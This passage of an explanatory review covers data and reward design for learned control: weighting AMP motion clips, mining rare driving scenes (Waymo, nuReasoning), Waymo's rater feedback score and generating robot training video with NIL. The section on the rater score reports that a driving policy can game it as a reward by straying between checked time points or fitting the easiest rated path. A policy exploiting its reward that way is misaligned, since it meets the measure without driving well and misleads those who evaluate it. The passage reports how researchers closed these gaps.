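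The relevance then determines the weight of each clip:

w(c, x) = exp(α·R(c, x)) / average of exp(α·R(c, x′))

where α sets how sharply the weights differ, and the average runs over the clips x′. Suppose 90 per cent of the clips show walking and 10 per cent running, and exp(α·R) for a distant target is 1 for walking and 9 for running. The average is 0.9·1 + 0.1·9 = 1.8, so walking clips get a weight of 0.56 and running clips a weight of 5. Each kind now supplies half of the effective training data for distant targets.

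The weights train a small additional network, the adapter, without changing the original discriminator. The adapter receives the context and corrects the discriminator's score. By the end of training, long walking clips were favoured for nearby targets in front of the character, and fast running for distant ones.

To test the method on unbalanced data, Mo and colleagues repeated every walking clip up to 100 times and left the other clips unchanged. The character had to reach a target, and the table shows its total task reward.

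| Copies of each walking clip | Ordinary AMP | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 467 |
| 2 | 395 | 461 |
| 5 | 382 | 462 |
| 20 | 361 | 458 |
| 100 | 361 | 454 |

Copying the walking data reduced ordinary AMP's reward by 11.5 per cent and that of the version with learned weights by 2.8 per cent. Ordinary AMP's loss is small for what may have been a large imbalance. If the library was similar to the mixed set that Peng and colleagues used for their speed task, the copying raised the share of walking from about 53 to 99 per cent. On the original library, the learned weights raised the reward by 14 per cent, which is more than ordinary AMP lost because of the imbalance.

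It isn't clear that the weights made the method robust. On a ball-dribbling task, ordinary AMP scored 319 and the full method 456, but an adapter that gave every clip the same weight scored 441, so most of the gain came from giving the style reward the context. On a dodging task, however, the equal-weight adapter scored 430, barely above AMP's 424, and the full method scored 458. Mo and colleagues did not test the equal-weight adapter on the unbalanced library.

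Weights also seem to have limits. If running made up 1 per cent of the clips in the earlier example, the same factor of 9 would raise its effective share to just 8 per cent. The program also computes the weights within each batch, so a clip that isn't in the batch gets no weight.

The method needs three extra networks and must relearn the weights for each task. It was tested only in simulation, and the tests measured task reward but not how natural the movement was. Some of the gain could therefore come from a style reward that has become easier to satisfy. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover behaviour that is absent from the clips.

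### Searching an archive for rare traffic scenes

For driving, a company with a large archive can search it for rare scenes instead of repeating the few it has already released. Waymo did this for its end-to-end driving dataset, in which a system has to turn camera images directly into a path. Xu and colleagues searched the archive for 11 categories of scene, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins, debris and special vehicles. They used rules for most categories, such as flagging a vehicle that cuts across the car's lane, and Google's Gemini model for one category, to look for unusual objects. People then reviewed the results, leaving the 0.03 per cent of driving mentioned earlier.

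Xu and colleagues give the dataset's length as about 12 hours, but its 4,021 segments of 20 seconds add up to 22.3 hours. A bigger problem for a reward model is that the released data omit the positions of other road users, which the search relied on. They include only camera images, the car's own motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. As with other camera datasets, a reward designer would first have to detect the surrounding cars. The segments also mix human and automated driving, and the cities are anonymous, so nobody can check the driving against local customs.

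Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, offer about 105 hours of difficult driving from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston, with maps and boxes around other road users. They selected it in four steps:

1. They cut driving logs from Motional into 30-second clips, which gave more than 100,000 candidates.
2. Gemini watched the front-camera video and scored each clip from 1 (routine) to 10 (extremely rare and dangerous).
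3. Human experts checked every clip that scored 5 or more, and confirmed about 82 per cent of them.
4. The experts marked the moment at which the car had to make a decision, and the team kept the ten seconds on either side of it.

This produced 20,000 clips, but few are extreme. About 81 per cent scored 5 or 6, and only 0.4 per cent (about 80 clips) scored 9 or 10.

To be included, a clip had to show an unusual object and the car responding to it, for example by braking, waiting or changing lanes. This suits a dataset about decisions, but it can distort how often each behaviour appears even more than Waymo's search for interactions does. If 100 of 1,000 cars slow down for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the dataset can include only those 100, and a reward model trained on them would give a low score to a car that rightly drove past.

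Normal driving made up 44.3 per cent of the candidate pool, which Motional had already filtered, and none of the final set. Huang and colleagues state that their difficulty levels do not represent "the natural frequency" of events in routine driving. Work zones make up a large share of the clips. When the team limited them to 20 per cent of the training data, their driving model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The limit also reduced the amount of data, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

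Training only on difficult scenes seems to make a model worse at other driving. The team's model scored 72.7 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan, after training on *nuReasoning*, compared with 82.0 after training on NAVSIM itself. The model trained on NAVSIM scored 52.6 on *nuReasoning*, compared with 65.0 for one trained on *nuReasoning* with the same kind of supervision. Differences between the datasets' sensors may explain part of both gaps.

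It therefore makes sense to mix rare scenes with ordinary driving, though the right proportion isn't obvious. Matching the 0.03 per cent in Waymo's archive would mean adding only about 23 minutes of rare scenes, or 69 segments, to nuPlan's 1,282 hours, which would have little effect on a discriminator. With a much larger share, the reward model would score emergencies as normal driving. One way to avoid this is to give the reward model the scene's category as an input, so that it compares driving near debris with other driving near debris. Both datasets include the categories needed for this, but each new scene would need a category too.

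### Rating the trajectories

More scenes still don't show which driving was good. Waymo's rater feedback score adds this information for its end-to-end dataset. Raters first watch the whole segment and choose the moment when the critical event becomes visible. They then score three possible paths for the next five seconds, taking off points for faults as described earlier. To score a new path, the program compares it with these three:

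1. It measures how far the new path is from each rated path after three seconds and after five seconds, both sideways and along the direction of travel.
2. It divides each distance by a tolerance. At three seconds the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise, and at five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. These limits apply from 11 metres per second upwards and shrink to half for cars that are nearly stationary.
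3. If both results are at most 1, the new path gets the rated path's full score s. Otherwise it gets s·0.1^(m − 1), where m is the larger result.
4. It takes the highest score among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose a fast-moving car's planned path is still close to a path rated 10 after three seconds but is 2.7 metres to one side of it after five. The score at three seconds is 10. At five seconds, m = 2.7/1.8 = 1.5, so the score is 10·0.1^0.5 = 3.2. If the other rated paths are far away, the final score is the average of the two, 6.6.

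Human ratings of the paths record which options are worse, as rankings do for chatbots, so a reward model can learn that a path is bad instead of just unusual. The ratings can also show that the recorded driving was not the best available. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logged paths average 8.13 out of 10, whereas a reward for matching the log would have treated every one of them as perfect.

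Across 19 systems submitted to Waymo, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between how closely a system followed the logged paths and how highly raters scored it. One of the systems closest to the logged paths had a much lower rater score than most others. They also compare two systems trained with reinforcement learning. Poutine, which used the rater score as its reward, scored 7.99, and AutoVLA, which used distance from the log, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reward, but the systems also differed in their training data.

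The score was designed for evaluation, and Lu and colleagues identify two ways a policy can exploit it when it is used as a reward. The score checks a path at only two points in time, so the path can stray between them. It also takes the highest of the three results, so a policy can learn to fit whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. They therefore check the path every second and replace the maximum with a weighted average whose weights depend only on the ratings.

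With this reward, the policy's standard rater score rose from about 7.7 to 8.2 on 100 held-out sequences. Over all 438 sequences, including the 338 used for training, it rose from 7.4 to 8.6. The larger gain suggests that the policy partly memorised the rated scenes. The held-out gain is probably slightly inflated too, because the team used the same 100 sequences to choose the best version of the policy.

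Ratings also can't help a policy that generates only similar paths. Lu and colleagues sampled 128 paths per scene from ordinary imitation models and picked the one with the best rater score, but these picks still scored lower on average than the logged paths. When they had their own model generate paths for eight intentions, such as turning, braking or changing lanes, the best of 128 paths averaged 9.14.

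The floor of 4 creates another problem for training. A plan far from all three rated paths scores 4 whether it is a crash or a sensible alternative that the raters never saw, and a plan that exactly follows a path rated 1 also scores 4. Because all these plans get the same reward, it can't train the policy to choose the better ones, so a separate collision penalty is still necessary.

The main cost is people's time. The 479 public segments provide about 1,400 rated paths, while the chatbot reward model described earlier learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Two other sources of judgements are easier to scale:

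- **Labels from a language model.** For *nuReasoning*, Gemini listed alternative actions and labelled each one safe, suboptimal or unsafe, and experts reviewed the labels. This covers about 57,000 moments. The experts agreed with about 76 per cent of the original labels and corrected or removed the rest. The labels apply to actions such as braking or changing lanes, so they don't show how hard to brake.
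- **Takeovers.** *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses moments when a person took control from an automated car. It treats driving in the six seconds before a takeover as a negative example. Such labels come free with road testing, but they cover only the mistakes that the current system makes, and a cautious safety driver may take over when nothing is wrong.

### Generating video for a body nobody recorded

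Sometimes the missing data concern the body itself. Few people have motion capture of a four-legged robot, and converting human clips to an unusual body can fail. Albaba, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NIL*, replace the recordings with a video from a generative model. The method needs one picture of the robot and a short text description of the task:

1. A video model receives the picture and the description, and generates a video of the robot performing the task.
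2. A policy controls the same robot in a physics simulator, which renders its movement as a second video.
3. At each step, the reward adds together two measures of similarity between the videos and a set of penalties.

One measure uses a network trained to recognise actions in video to convert eight frames of each video into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. The other measures how much the robot's outline overlaps in the two videos. The penalties discourage high torque, abrupt changes of action, fast rotation, slipping feet and a tilted torso. The video doesn't specify joint torques, so the policy has to discover by trial and error which ones produce a similar movement.

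The team trained four robots to walk, each from one generated video, and compared the results with AMP policies trained on 25 motion-capture recordings. Faster, more stable walking scores higher.

| Robot | Generated video | AMP with motion capture | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 396 | 394 | 400 |
| Talos (humanoid) | 353 | 231 | 400 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 357 | 393 | 400 |
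| Unitree A1 (four-legged) | 290 | 287 | 300 |

Generated video did about as well as motion capture across two robots, with better results on Talos and worse results on the G1. The H1 also learned from generated video to sit on a chair, hang from a bar and balance on a board, and it succeeded every time. A policy trained on hand-written rewards for these tasks also succeeded every time, so the benefit of generated video there was that nobody had to write the reward formulas.

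The walking score is a weak measure of how much the robot learned from the video. When Albaba and colleagues removed both measures of similarity and kept only the penalties, the H1 still scored 364, although it failed to walk straight and made overly large leg movements. Adding the video raised the score by only about 32 points but made a much larger difference to the gait.

Generated motion can also introduce errors. Video models often produce physically impossible movements. The simulator prevents the robot from copying these exactly, but it can't correct a movement that is odd but physically possible. With a video from an older version of the Kling video model, the H1 learned an unbalanced gait in which its legs moved differently from each other. The newer version produced a much more natural walk, though the two versions' scores were similar. On the G1, motion capture produced a more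 natural gait than video did, and on Talos the walk learned from video looked less natural than the team wanted.

A single camera view also leaves depth ambiguous, so different movements can look alike in the video. The video model's training data are usually unknown, whereas a motion-capture library has a countable number of performers and hours, so a user can't tell whether a generated limp reflects how injured people walk or how actors limp in films. Watching the finished movement is therefore essential, and for a human-like body it is worth comparing the movement with at least a few real recordings.
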